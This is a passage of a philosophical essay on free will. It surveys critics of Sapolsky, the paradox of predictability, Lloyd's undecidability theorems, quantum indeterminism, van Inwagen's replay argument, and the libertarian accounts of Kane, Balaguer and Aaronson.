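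In a review of *Determined*, Fischer makes the related complaint that Sapolsky builds the absence of determinism into his definition of free will, and so never has to argue that free will and determinism are incompatible. Fischer finds no argument in the book against any of the main compatibilist accounts. The graduation story, for instance, shows only that if determinism is true, different histories would have led to different lives. It doesn't show whether the graduate acted freely in the life he actually had. Fischer thinks the graduate could have acted freely if he could recognise and respond to reasons.

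The two also disagree about what follows from the history of medicine. People stopped blaming epileptics for their seizures when they understood the cause, and Sapolsky expects the same to happen with the rest of behaviour. According to a profile in the Los Angeles Times, *Stanford scientist, after decades of study, concludes* (2023), his view means treating a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian like one who has had a heart attack. Fischer thinks it is hasty to generalise from epilepsy to all behaviour. An explanation excuses someone only if it reveals the right kind of cause, such as a seizure that takes away her ability to act on reasons. An upbringing that helps to explain why someone returned a lost wallet is different, because it worked partly by teaching her to think about the owner.

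Fischer is right that Sapolsky has not ruled out compatibilism, but this objection doesn't refute Sapolsky's argument about luck. That argument is incomplete without the premise that people can't deserve blame for what comes entirely from things they didn't control. Strawson's regress is one attempt to support that premise, and a sceptic can use it without Sapolsky's definition. The detail of the biological evidence makes the premise feel more compelling, but the evidence can't establish what people deserve.

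Balaguer also denies that Sapolsky has established determinism. In what Balaguer calls a torn decision, a person has to choose between options that seem equally good to her. She might be offered a job she would love in a city she hates, with a deadline that forces her to answer while she is still torn. Her genes, childhood and hormones could fully explain why she is torn between these two options and still leave the odds at 50/50. So listing many influences on her decision doesn't show that together they determine it. Balaguer thinks there is no good evidence either way on whether any torn decisions are in fact undetermined.

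Sapolsky replies that such a view makes free will a name for our ignorance. Scientists keep finding biological causes where people once saw none, he says, so his opponents should have to show where free will fits in. That criticism would be fair if Balaguer inferred free will from the gaps in neuroscience, but he concludes only that the question is open, and past discoveries don't settle it. The neuroscientist Peter Tse goes further. He told the Los Angeles Times that identical inputs to the brain often produce different responses, and that behaviour varies too much to be predetermined. But the variation could come from small differences nobody measured.

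### Can complex organisation create control?

A third group of critics thinks Sapolsky overlooks how a complex system's organisation can give it real control over what it does, control that is not visible in its parts. *More Determined Than Scientific?* compares the brain to an arch. The bricks keep their ordinary properties, but the shape of the arch limits where each one can go and how weight passes between them. Stuart Doyle, who like List looks for free will at the level of the whole agent, argues that a person's will, not her brain molecules, is causally relevant at that scale. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *An unconvincing attack on Robert Sapolsky’s argument for determinism* (2024), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that emergent behaviour may be unpredictable but still derives from the physics of the parts.

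Both sides can be right about this. Everything an arch does results from the physics of its bricks, but the same bricks in a heap would not hold up a roof. Sapolsky does not deny that the whole affects the conditions in which its parts operate, but he denies that this gives anyone the control that praise and blame require.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, tries to show that being too complex to predict does give a system free will. He compares a person making a decision to a judge passing sentence. No set of laws and precedents could settle every sentence mechanically, because cases differ in too many ways for anyone to fix the weight of each factor beforehand, so a judge has to weigh the factors afresh. Mitchell argues that brains face the same difficulty in new situations, and that a person's decision therefore can't be the output of a pre-set procedure.

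Nobody could write down the right response to every situation beforehand, but it doesn't follow that a system has free will, because a fixed procedure doesn't need such a list. Rule 22 has only eight entries, one for each pattern of three boxes, and it gives a definite next row for any starting row, including ones nobody has tried. Sapolsky similarly says that brains deal with an endless variety of situations by generalising and sorting them into categories, and that our history determines which categories we use.

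Mitchell's claim that the person herself weighs the reasons is easier to defend. If she weighed them differently, she would act differently, and people can also work on how they weigh them, for example by practising self-control. Sapolsky accepts that people reflect on themselves and change as a result, but he attributes this to their history too. Mitchell thinks this is circular, because it denies that people have free will now on the ground that they never had it before. Sapolsky says his opponents argue in a similar circle when they explain a free choice by an earlier choice of character. A compatibilist can avoid both circles by asking only whether the person's present weighing of reasons affects what she does.

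A system has control because of how it is organised, not because it is unpredictable. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room because of how its parts fit together, and its behaviour is easy to predict. If brains have a more valuable kind of control, that is also because of how they are organised, and they would still have it if someone could predict them.

### Why complexity and freedom seem to go together

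The conclusion of the four-step argument still holds, although step 2 covers only some of the cases. If a system is unpredictable because observers lack information, their ignorance can't make it free. A system can also be unpredictable because there is no shortcut to working out what it will do. That is a property of the system itself, but the simple automata apparently have it too, without having anything like a will.

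The argument shows that being too complex to predict doesn't give a system free will, but it doesn't show that complex systems lack free will. Storms are complex and unfree, and that doesn't make people unfree. There is even a reason to expect free agents, if there are any, to be hard to predict. A loan officer who takes account of the letter from the applicant who was in hospital must understand language, know something about illness and judge whether the story is plausible. A system that can do all this has to be complicated, and its answers will depend on many details that an observer is likely to miss. Unlike the bank's program, which is hard to predict only because it has so many rules, the loan officer may be hard to predict because she is responding to so many reasons.

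## Can a predictor that is part of the world always succeed?

A box could have a red light, a green light and a slot for cards, and be wired to flash red when someone inserts a card marked "green" and green when someone inserts a card marked "red". Such a box would be easy to build and would involve no chance. If you watch a friend insert a "green" card, you can be sure that the red light will flash. But if you have to predict the light by inserting a card yourself, you will always be wrong, because the box flashes the color that isn't on the card.

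Unlike many failed forecasts, this one can't be explained by a lack of information or computing power. Suppose the machine choosing the card has complete information about the state of the world and the laws of nature, and can do any calculation it needs. If determinism is true, the state and the laws fix which light will flash, so the machine should be able to work it out. Yet whichever card it inserts will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and some have hoped that it shows there is room for freedom in a deterministic world.

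### From Popper to Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. One of his arguments used Gödel's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent mathematical system can't prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a machine can't predict whether it will later manage to answer a question about the consistency of the information it holds. Rummens and Cuypers, who revived the debate after decades of neglect in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), think this argument fails because a better machine would reject mathematical questions and print an error message, a response it could easily predict.

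The brain researcher Donald MacKay tried to base free will on a related idea in the 1960s. He held that a prediction of someone's choice is true only if it would stay true whether or not she heard and believed it. Since hearing a prediction could change her mind, no prediction meets this condition, and her choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. This condition is too strict. Suppose a man is going to vote yes, but would vote no if someone told him that prediction. If nobody tells him, the prediction is true.

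Michael Scriven's 1965 version doesn't use a card. His contrary agent has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so it works out the prediction for itself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none, and he took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. But a computer could do what his agent does. Critics such as David Lewis and I. J. Good treated the situation as a race, which the faster calculator wins. Speed doesn't matter in the version with the card, because the box always responds after the card goes in.

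### Predicting from inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven failed to distinguish an external predictor, which is outside the world, from an embedded one. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the world it predicts, so its predictions are events with causes and effects.

Suppose a machine that is part of the world has to print 0 or 1 on Monday to predict how a woman will vote on Tuesday. She always reads the printout and votes the other way. Let P be the printed number and A her vote. The prediction is correct only if P = A, but she always votes so that A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

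Her vote is still determined. If the engineers have set the machine to print 0 whenever it finds no solution, it will print 0 and she will vote 1. An external predictor can foresee both events, and so can the machine, but if the machine printed 1, she would vote 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between a predictor inside the world and one outside it by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the starting state and the laws give two equations that already fix the internal predictor's prediction, P, and the action it is meant to predict, A. Requiring P to equal A adds a third equation but no new unknown, so the three may have no solution. An external predictor's forecast is not an event in the world, so it adds a third unknown, which can always be set equal to A.

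Most predictions made from within the world can still succeed, because making them hardly affects the thing predicted. An astronomer's calculations have a tiny gravitational effect on Jupiter, but she can ignore it. Predictions about people are more troublesome because people can respond to them. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote, and that investors base their decisions on other people's predictions.

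A sealed prediction avoids the paradox. If the machine's printout stays in an envelope until Wednesday, the woman doesn't know what to defy, and the machine can print the right number. She could still defeat it in Scriven's way, by working out what the printout says, but she would need enough information and computing power to reproduce the machine's calculation. So the paradox does little to reassure someone who worries that her life is predictable. A record of all her choices, sealed at her birth and opened after her death, could be entirely correct. Alvin Goldman argued that a person might even read such a record during her life without falsifying it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that this is possible, but only in a world where she happens to go along with everything she reads.

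### Why the machine fails

Ismael asks how a machine inside the world could learn the world's complete state. In Newton's physics, no list of past events rules out interference from something not on the list. The list fixes the future only with the added claim that nothing else exists, which no amount of observation can establish.

In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. What happens here at noon tomorrow can depend on events happening now almost a light-day away, or about 26 billion kilometres. News of the most distant events cannot arrive until shortly before noon tomorrow, which is too late for the machine to fill in the card.

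This is a good reason to doubt that a perfect embedded predictor could exist, but it doesn't explain the failure with the box. Someone who knows how the box works doesn't need information from deep space to predict it, but she still fails if she has to use the card. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar point against explanations that appeal to imperfect measurement. An engineer could give the box a lever that works anywhere within a wide range, so a slightly inaccurate measurement would be good enough. Ismael herself says that a full solution has a second part, which is that the prediction interferes with the event it predicts.

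Dorst defends an explanation that Ismael held and later gave up. On a view derived from David Hume, the laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens. The laws then depend partly on future events, so they are not yet available to a machine that will encounter such a box. This explanation is only as plausible as that view of laws, which many philosophers reject.

Leiden University's Victor Gijsbers, in a 2023 paper called *The paradox of predictability*, traces the unpredictability to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing's proof that no program can always answer it uses a program that works much like the box:

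1. Suppose a program called Tester always answers this question correctly.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, which receives the text of any program and uses Tester to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
3. If Tester's answer is "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever Tester answers about it is wrong, so no such Tester can exist.

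Gijsbers also suggests that the paradox still seems strange to people who follow the logic because we tend to assume that reasoning and predicting well is always up to us. The paradox shows that our surroundings can prevent us from doing so.

In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) says that the comparison with the halting problem doesn't help explain the paradox. That seems too dismissive, since both involve giving a prediction to something designed to falsify it. But Turing's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and the box responds at once, so we don't need the theorem to see why the card is wrong.

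### Does the paradox leave room for free will?

Syrakos would like libertarianism to be true, but he argues that the paradox supports neither libertarianism nor compatibilism. He imagines a row of five dominoes and a heavy block. You must predict whether the last domino will fall by placing the block in one of two slots. The near slot means "it will fall", but a block there props the domino up. The far slot means "it will stand", but a block there lets the domino fall.

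You can't succeed. Described without mentioning prediction, your task is to prop the domino up and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stay up. The laws of this small world rule out both. Syrakos concludes that the task is impossible because the laws are strict, not because they leave anything open.

A reviewer of an earlier draft, writing on Qeios (2023), objected that the paradox bears on how determinism relates to predictability. A demon may be unable to predict whether it will move in an hour, although it will either move or stay. The objection seems right, since the paradox shows that a future can be fixed even though no predictor inside the world can correctly announce it. But the objection doesn't undermine Syrakos's conclusion about free will, because the last domino is unpredictable in the same way as the contrary voter.

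Syrakos also argues that no computer can completely predict itself. Suppose one could do so at twice real speed. After 5 seconds, it would hold a full description of its own state at 10 seconds. But at 10 seconds it would hold a full description of its state at 20 seconds, so the first description must contain the second, which must contain a third, and so on. No finite memory can hold all these descriptions. The argument rules out only complete self-prediction, so you can still predict that you will drink coffee tomorrow without describing every cell in your brain.

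Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, makes a more modest claim for the paradox. She argues that free will can exist only if what she calls scientific determinism is false, and she thinks the impossibility of self-prediction refutes that doctrine. This would remove at most one obstacle to free will. By her own account, agents that follow entirely deterministic processes can't predict themselves either, and van Inwagen's Consequence Argument still applies to such agents.

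Rummens and Cuypers don't equate unpredictability with freedom either. A mindless machine can be as contrary as the voter, and a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed, just as someone predicted, is no less free if he saw no good reason to refuse. They see more promise in what they call take-it-or-leave-it control. Most people don't defy every prediction, but they can reject one for a reason. A man might be happy to hear that he will buy a certain car, then learn that the forecaster is a dealer who wants to manipulate him, and decide against it. He could have this ability in a deterministic world. It looks like a case of reasons-responsiveness, with the prediction among the things he considers. He would have the same capacity if nobody ever made predictions about him.

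Ismael is cautious about free will, but she thinks the ability to override any revealed prediction has a good claim to be the sense in which we are free. She compares a decision to a prediction that makes itself true. If someone asks the machine which word it is about to display, any word it displays will be the right answer. Similarly, when you ask yourself what you will decide, whatever answer you settle on is your decision, so it can't be wrong. She adds that nothing in your causal past fixes a decision until you make it, because some of what the decision depends on has not yet reached you.

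An incompatibilist can reply that everything your decision depends on has reached you by the time you make it. If determinism is true, the state of a large enough region of space before your birth, together with the laws of nature, fixes your decision. Neither that state nor those laws were up to you, even if nobody could have collected the information in time to predict what you would decide.

### Lloyd's two theorems

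Lloyd uses Turing's result to explain why people feel free. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate how any decider reaches its decisions, since computers can simulate the known laws of physics. A general method of prediction would have to determine, for any decider and any yes-or-no question, whether the decider will answer "yes", answer "no" or never decide. Such a method would identify the programs that never finish and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no general method can do. Many individual decisions are still predictable, but no general procedure can tell in advance which ones.

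Real deciders don't have forever. Lloyd's second theorem therefore gives each one a limit of T steps of computation and counts silence at the deadline as "no". Every decision is now predictable, since a predictor can run the decider for T steps and look at the result. But Lloyd adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no general method can always find the answer within T steps. Imagine an endless table of all the deciders with this limit and their answers to every question. It might begin like this, with a contrary decider added below:

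| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider reverses each answer on the diagonal, in bold. It disagrees with Decider 1 on Question 1, with Decider 2 on Question 2 and so on, so it can't be any of the deciders in the table. Now suppose a general method could find any entry within T steps. The contrary decider could use it to look up the diagonal entry and reverse it, which would take hardly any longer. It would then count as a decider with a limit of T steps, and it would have to be in the table after all. This contradiction shows that any general method must sometimes take longer than T. (In the full proof, T grows with the length of the question and of the decider's program.)

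Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself takes more work than being yourself. He sometimes goes further and says that predicting anyone's decision takes at least as much effort as making it. The theorem doesn't show this, because it is about methods that work for every decider, unlike computational irreducibility, which is a property of a particular process. Lloyd's wife, for example, could predict him more easily. When they had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, she knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, even though he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible.

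The theorem is also about the number of steps a computation takes rather than the time, so a computer a thousand times as fast as the decider can take a hundred times as many steps and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain and reaches her decision before she does, which he thinks she would find demoralising. Neither of his theorems rules out a faster outsider predicting a given person.

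The first theorem is also limited because this kind of undecidability requires unlimited memory. Suppose a machine's entire state is ten bits and it receives no new input, so it has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and because it is deterministic, it will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for 1,024 steps therefore settles whether it ever stops. The same method works in principle for any machine with a finite number of states, although the number of steps needed quickly becomes enormous as memory grows. Lloyd added his second result because he recognised that the first depends on unlimited time and memory.

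### Why does choosing feel free?

Lloyd turns his results into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider, but it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system decides which programs run, has to allocate memory to itself as well as to them, and must run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. Lloyd thinks it seems to meet the criteria for free will, though it need not be conscious.

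But the test is only about whether a decider would believe that it is free, and even then it is easy to cheat. An engineer could build the four right answers into a machine that has no beliefs, and a language model could give them whether or not it can predict itself.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) think Lloyd misidentifies the source of the feeling. They describe a robot in a deterministic world. At each tick of a clock, many specialised processors in its brain compete to put an idea into a small short-term memory, which broadcasts the winning idea to all of them. The Blums call these broadcasts conscious thoughts.

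When the robot has to choose a chess move, it broadcasts the question to its processors. They respond with suggestions and likely consequences until it settles on the move it rates best. Throughout, it knows that it has several options, that it can compare them and that the decision will come from inside itself. According to the Blums, this knowledge produces the feeling of freedom. The robot can't know its move before it has finished deliberating, but they deny that this is why it feels free.

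Ordinary experience supports the Blums. People can seldom predict their next hiccup, and hiccups don't feel free. A man who knows he will order his usual lunch can still feel free when he orders it. Ismael has a different objection to Lloyd. Even if you could simulate your own decision very quickly, you could look at the result and then do the opposite, so a lack of computing power isn't what stops you from predicting yourself.

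The Blums write that the robot can "rightly" believe in its own free will. This is confusing, because they also define free will as the ability to violate physics and accept that nothing can do that. Few philosophers would accept this definition, since even libertarians don't generally think that people break the laws of nature. The robot can, however, rightly believe that it has several options and will take the one it judges best. A compatibilist might count choosing in this way as part of free will, while a sceptic would say that this belief explains why people are so sure they have free will when they don't.

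### Can undecidability make people free?

Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, argues that undecidability gives people free will and not only the feeling of it. He starts from the idea that a free agent could have done otherwise. Before someone chooses, he says, there is no action yet to depart from, only expectations, so the ability to do otherwise must be the ability to do something unexpected. Because it is easy to surprise other people, he requires that a free agent be able to surprise even Laplace's all-knowing intelligence.

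Doyle argues that people can surprise even this intelligence, drawing on work by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues on what makes a system undecidable. The system must be able to process descriptions of itself, negate its own output and use unlimited memory. Doyle says people meet the first two conditions because they think about themselves and invented the liar paradox ("this statement is false"). He thinks they also meet the third because a person can think of any whole number, and there are infinitely many.

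One objection is that brains are finite. Doyle replies by treating the brain as "functionally infinite", because nobody could exhaust its possible patterns in a lifetime. Even if each of its 100 billion neurons could only be on or off, he argues, there would be 2^100,000,000,000 patterns, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Continuous quantities, such as the direction in which each neurotransmitter molecule points, might make the number infinite. He concedes that he has no mathematical proof that people are undecidable.

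A huge but finite number of states does not make a system unpredictable to Laplace's intelligence, because the loop argument about the ten-bit machine works for any finite number, and the intelligence can handle large numbers. Infinite memory would not make the system unpredictable either, because undecidability concerns what a system does with no time limit, such as whether it ever stops. To predict what a woman will order for lunch on Friday, the intelligence only has to calculate as far as Friday.

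Doyle repeated the argument in a later essay, and Coyne replied to it on Why Evolution Is True. Coyne fairly objects that Doyle gives no example of undecidability in a living thing, but he goes too far in suggesting that there are none in physics either. Doyle's 2022 paper cites a proof that the spectral gap, a property of materials, is undecidable. That proof is about an idealised material of unlimited size, so it gives us little reason to expect the same of a brain.

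Coyne also argues that unpredictability, whether it comes from quantum mechanics or computation, does not support the case for free will unless a person's will can affect her molecules in some non-physical way. This will not persuade Doyle, a compatibilist who thinks a person's will can cause her actions without interfering with physics.

A better objection is that Doyle confuses what is fixed with what anyone can foresee. In the later essay, he claims that there is no fact about how an undecidable system will behave until it behaves. But he also quotes a definition by the information theorist Charles Bennett, on which undecidable behaviour is determined even though nobody can predict it. When an incompatibilist asks whether a woman can do otherwise, he is asking whether the past and the laws of nature leave her more than one option, not whether she can surprise anyone. He can ask this before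 or after she chooses. If she is deterministic, the past and the laws leave her only one option, even if she is undecidable.

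## Would unpredictability in principle give a system free will?

Suppose the past and the laws of nature leave open which of two lunches a woman will order. Even an external predictor could not know which she will choose, because nothing yet settles it. Libertarians think free will requires this kind of indeterminism, and the physical world may well be indeterministic. But the timing of a radium atom's decay would then be undetermined in the same way, so it isn't obvious how indeterminism would contribute to her free will.

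### What does quantum mechanics say about chance?

On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the state of the world determines only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Half the atoms in a lump of radium-226 decay within about 1,600 years, so a single atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that time. If it survives, it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next 1,600 years. A physicist who knows this has the best forecast anyone could have, and she still can't tell whether the atom will decay tomorrow or in ten thousand years.

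Albert Einstein thought the probabilities in quantum mechanics only reflected our ignorance of some deeper deterministic rule. In the 1960s, the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such rules. Aaronson explains the test as a game for two players who can't communicate. Each receives a 0 or a 1 at random and replies with a 0 or a 1. They win if their replies match, except when both receive a 1, in which case their replies must differ.

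Suppose the players fix their replies in advance. Let A₀ and A₁ be the first player's replies to 0 and 1, and B₀ and B₁ the second player's. To win every time, they need:

A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁

The first three conditions make all four replies equal, which contradicts the last. Any plan therefore loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases, so the players can win at most 75% of the time. But if each player has one of a pair of entangled particles and bases the reply on a measurement of it, they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed that entangled particles beat the 75% limit, which they couldn't do if they carried ready-made answers to every measurement.

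A determinist can account for the quantum experiments by supposing either that distant particles influence each other instantaneously, as in Bohm's theory, or that the particles' properties are correlated in advance with the measurements experimenters will choose. Aaronson thinks the second option would make determinism empty, and he regards indeterminism as about as well established as evolution. Balaguer, who defends libertarianism, thinks it is an open question whether any quantum event is undetermined. Aaronson's comparison seems too strong while Bohm's theory remains viable.

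The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen called a related result the "Free Will Theorem". They proved that if experimenters can freely choose what to measure, and nothing travels faster than light, then the particles' responses are not fixed in advance either. Aaronson points out that dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters without affecting the result. The theorem shows that the particles' responses involve fresh randomness, which is much less than most people mean by free will.

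### Van Inwagen's replay argument

If nothing determines a choice, it may seem like luck. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, quoted in Langara College's *Libertarianism* (2016), said he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Widerker and Schnall, in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, report the standard reply that the luck objection begs the question by assuming that every undetermined choice is random.

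Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, gives an argument that undetermined choices are random. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, her choice is undetermined, and she lies. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets events run again, many times over. Because her choice is undetermined, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, supposes that Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. Anyone watching would conclude that she has about a 30% chance of lying in the next replay, as if she were a biased coin. Course notes from Notre Dame complete the argument: if it is random whether she lies on replay 5,087, it was random the first time too, because later replays can't have affected it.

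Fixed odds also constrain how often Alice is likely to lie. If she faced 1,000 such choices with a 30% chance of lying each time, the probability that she would lie between 270 and 330 times would be more than 95%. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, call this constraint "probability pressure" and conclude that a free choice would have to break the odds that physics sets, with help from something non-physical. But the odds constrain only the likely total, and nothing pushes Alice towards telling the truth after a run of lies.

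Buchak herself objects that van Inwagen assumes what he wants to prove. He expects the ratio to settle because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only to events that have a fixed probability. If Alice's choice has none, she might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The share of lies would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever, and nothing in the story makes this unlikely.

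In *The replay argument against agential control*, Pruss (2022) argues that even if the ratio of Alice's choices settled over many replays, this wouldn't count against her control. The possible results of an experiment can't all be evidence against the same hypothesis. Pruss thinks that Alice doing the same thing in every replay would count against her control, and that a ratio that never settled would count against it too or be neutral. So if her choices vary but their ratio settles, that must be neutral or count in favour of her control.

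These replies are good, but the worry about luck doesn't depend on whether the ratio settles. Suppose Alice lies in one replay and tells the truth in another. Her character, reasons and efforts are the same in both until the moment of choice, so nothing about her beforehand explains the difference. Shabo (2011), in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, avoids words such as "chance" and "luck" and challenges libertarians to explain how a free choice differs from an openly randomised outcome.

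### Kane on self-forming actions

The philosopher Robert Kane argues that an undetermined choice can be a person's own because she was trying to make it. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting that matters to her career sees an assault in an alley. She wants to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that she is making an effort to do each, and that the conflict stirs up chaotic activity in her brain, which magnifies quantum chance enough that either effort could succeed. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Similarly, a man who slams his arm down on a glass table to break it is responsible if it breaks, even if there was a chance that it wouldn't.

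Kane calls such choices self-forming actions, because they help form the character a person acts on later. He also uses them to answer Strawson's regress. Someone whose settled character makes her help without hesitation can be responsible for helping, if earlier undetermined choices made her that way. Aaronson suggests that self-forming actions might be common in childhood and early adulthood and become rare later, which would fit people becoming more predictable as they get older.

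This is a good answer to Smart's example, because he isn't trying to eat a slug. It works less well for the businesswoman, because she is making two efforts and nothing she does decides between them, whereas the man with the table makes a single effort that chance can only help or hinder. If she walks on to her meeting, she does so on purpose, but she had no further control over which of her purposes she would carry out.

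### Balaguer on torn decisions

Balaguer thinks most of what people do is determined or nearly so, including actions they perform without deciding, such as each step of a stroll, and decisions with an obvious best option. He accepts this because he doesn't think anyone should want an easy decision to be undetermined. On his account, which doesn't need two competing efforts, libertarian freedom matters only in torn decisions, and even there the past can settle everything except which of the equally good options the person chooses.

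Derk Pereboom argues, in an objection he first directed at Kane, that the agent disappears from this account. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), a philosophy blog, explains that on such views we can't properly trace the decision back to the agent. Her reasons leave the options equally likely, and nothing else about her settles which one she chooses.

Balaguer replies that the decision itself settles which option he chooses. When he chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the conscious thought "I'll go with chocolate" is a physical event in his brain, and if that event is undetermined, it is also what settles the matter in favor of chocolate. He considers the undetermined quantum events involved to be parts of the decision, not earlier events that push him into it, so he rejects the objection that they settle the choice and are outside his control. Saying that the quantum events settled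 it and the decision didn't would be as confused as saying that a baseball didn't really break a window because its particles did.

This shows that an undetermined decision needn't come from something alien to the person who makes it, but whether she controls the decision is less clear. Suppose the bank's engineers build their radioactive device into the loan program, making each decay part of a decision. By the same reasoning, the program's decision now settles which possible outcome occurs. Balaguer could answer that the program isn't conscious, and that it can't be torn because it has no reasons of its own. He would then need to explain how having reasons for both options and being conscious of choosing give a person control over which option she chooses.

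In a torn decision, chance at least does the person no harm, since she would act on good reasons either way, but blame is harder to justify. If Alice was torn, a libertarian has to say that she deserves blame in the replays where she lies and not in the others, although she was exactly the same person until she chose. The libertarian can reply that the choice is the difference, and that we blame her for that choice. This will satisfy someone who already thinks an undetermined choice can be up to a person, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

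### Aaronson's Knightian freedom

Buchak suggests another option for libertarians who agree that mere chance isn't freedom. They can say that a free act has no objective probability until the agent acts. Aaronson proposes how something like this could be physically possible.

Aaronson divides free will into two parts. A choice is free if nothing outside the person constrains it, and it is willed if it is really hers. He leaves the second part aside because a sceptic could always insist, whatever the evidence, that the real decider was God or an impersonating demon. He calls what remains Knightian freedom. A system has it if it is unpredictable by his strict definition, under which even accurate probabilities count as prediction. He admits that he is changing the question, and compares this to Turing's replacement of "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could pass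 for a human in a typed conversation. He thinks free will requires Knightian freedom but isn't the same thing.

A programming example shows the difference between ordinary chance and Knightian uncertainty. If a program crashes only when its random number generator produces 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely this will happen and may decide to accept the risk. If it crashes only when a user types 3456, she can't do the same calculation, because that may be the one number the user cares about. Some statisticians would say that the programmer must still have some probability in mind, which we could infer from the bets she accepts. Aaronson replies that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that rational people can start from different assumptions and never agree on the odds.

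### Could a brain be impossible to copy?

A brain has Knightian freedom only if something prevents a predictor from learning what it needs to know. Aaronson thinks the No-Cloning Theorem might do this. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, and anyone can copy it. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies plain 0s and 1s correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. The laws of quantum mechanics are linear, which means that the machine acts on each part of a combination separately. It therefore turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. But two true copies would be:

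(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two results agree only if a or b is zero, so the machine fails to copy any real combination.

In a thought experiment, tiny robots swarm through a living brain and record the strength of every connection between neurons. If everything relevant to thought and memory is in features of that size, the robots can record it without harming the brain. The quantum details they miss would add only noise with known probabilities, and the brain would be as predictable as a computer with a random number generator. But if some of what matters is in smaller, quantum features, measuring those features would change them. Nobody knows which is true. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, since delicate quantum states would hardly last in such a warm, wet place. His argument requires only the possibility that tiny quantum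 events sometimes tip a neuron into firing.

### What is a freebit?

Even if a quantum state can't be copied, a predictor may be able to describe it with probabilities by studying whatever produced it. Aaronson therefore introduces the freebit, a qubit that nobody could describe completely, even with probabilities, whatever else in the universe they measured. A freebit's history must lead back to the early universe without passing through anything, such as a laser, that could be measured to learn the freebit's state.

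Photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, are a possible example. One of them might hit an electron in someone's brain and nudge a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control when a neuron fires. The channel might then open and make the neuron fire, which could trigger other neurons and change the person's decision. But Aaronson sees two problems. The photons date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a predictor might be able to work out their states from the hot gas that emitted them. The photons also can't reach someone deep in a mine, who would apparently lose her freedom while she was there.

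Control is also a problem, because a decision that depends on an ancient photon seems no more up to the person than one that was fixed before her birth. Aaronson suggests that we can treat her decision as explaining the photon's earlier state, since the basic equations of physics work equally well in either direction of time. He allows this only for microscopic facts that have left no record, so her decision can't explain why the dinosaurs died out. Some of the remote past would then be up to us, which the Consequence Argument denies. But the equations permit this description without requiring it, so an incompatibilist can keep explaining the decision by the photon.

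Aaronson doesn't claim that freebits exist, but he does say what would refute the picture:

- Someone learns to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, or to give equally reliable probabilities for their choices.
- Physicists find a simple, complete description of the early universe and of our place in it, from which they could calculate those probabilities.
- Neuroscientists find that quantum events take far too long to affect decisions. Ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not.
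- The quantum events that affect decisions turn out to have other visible effects, which a predictor could measure instead.
- Physicists trace all the relevant quantum states to sources that a predictor could have measured.

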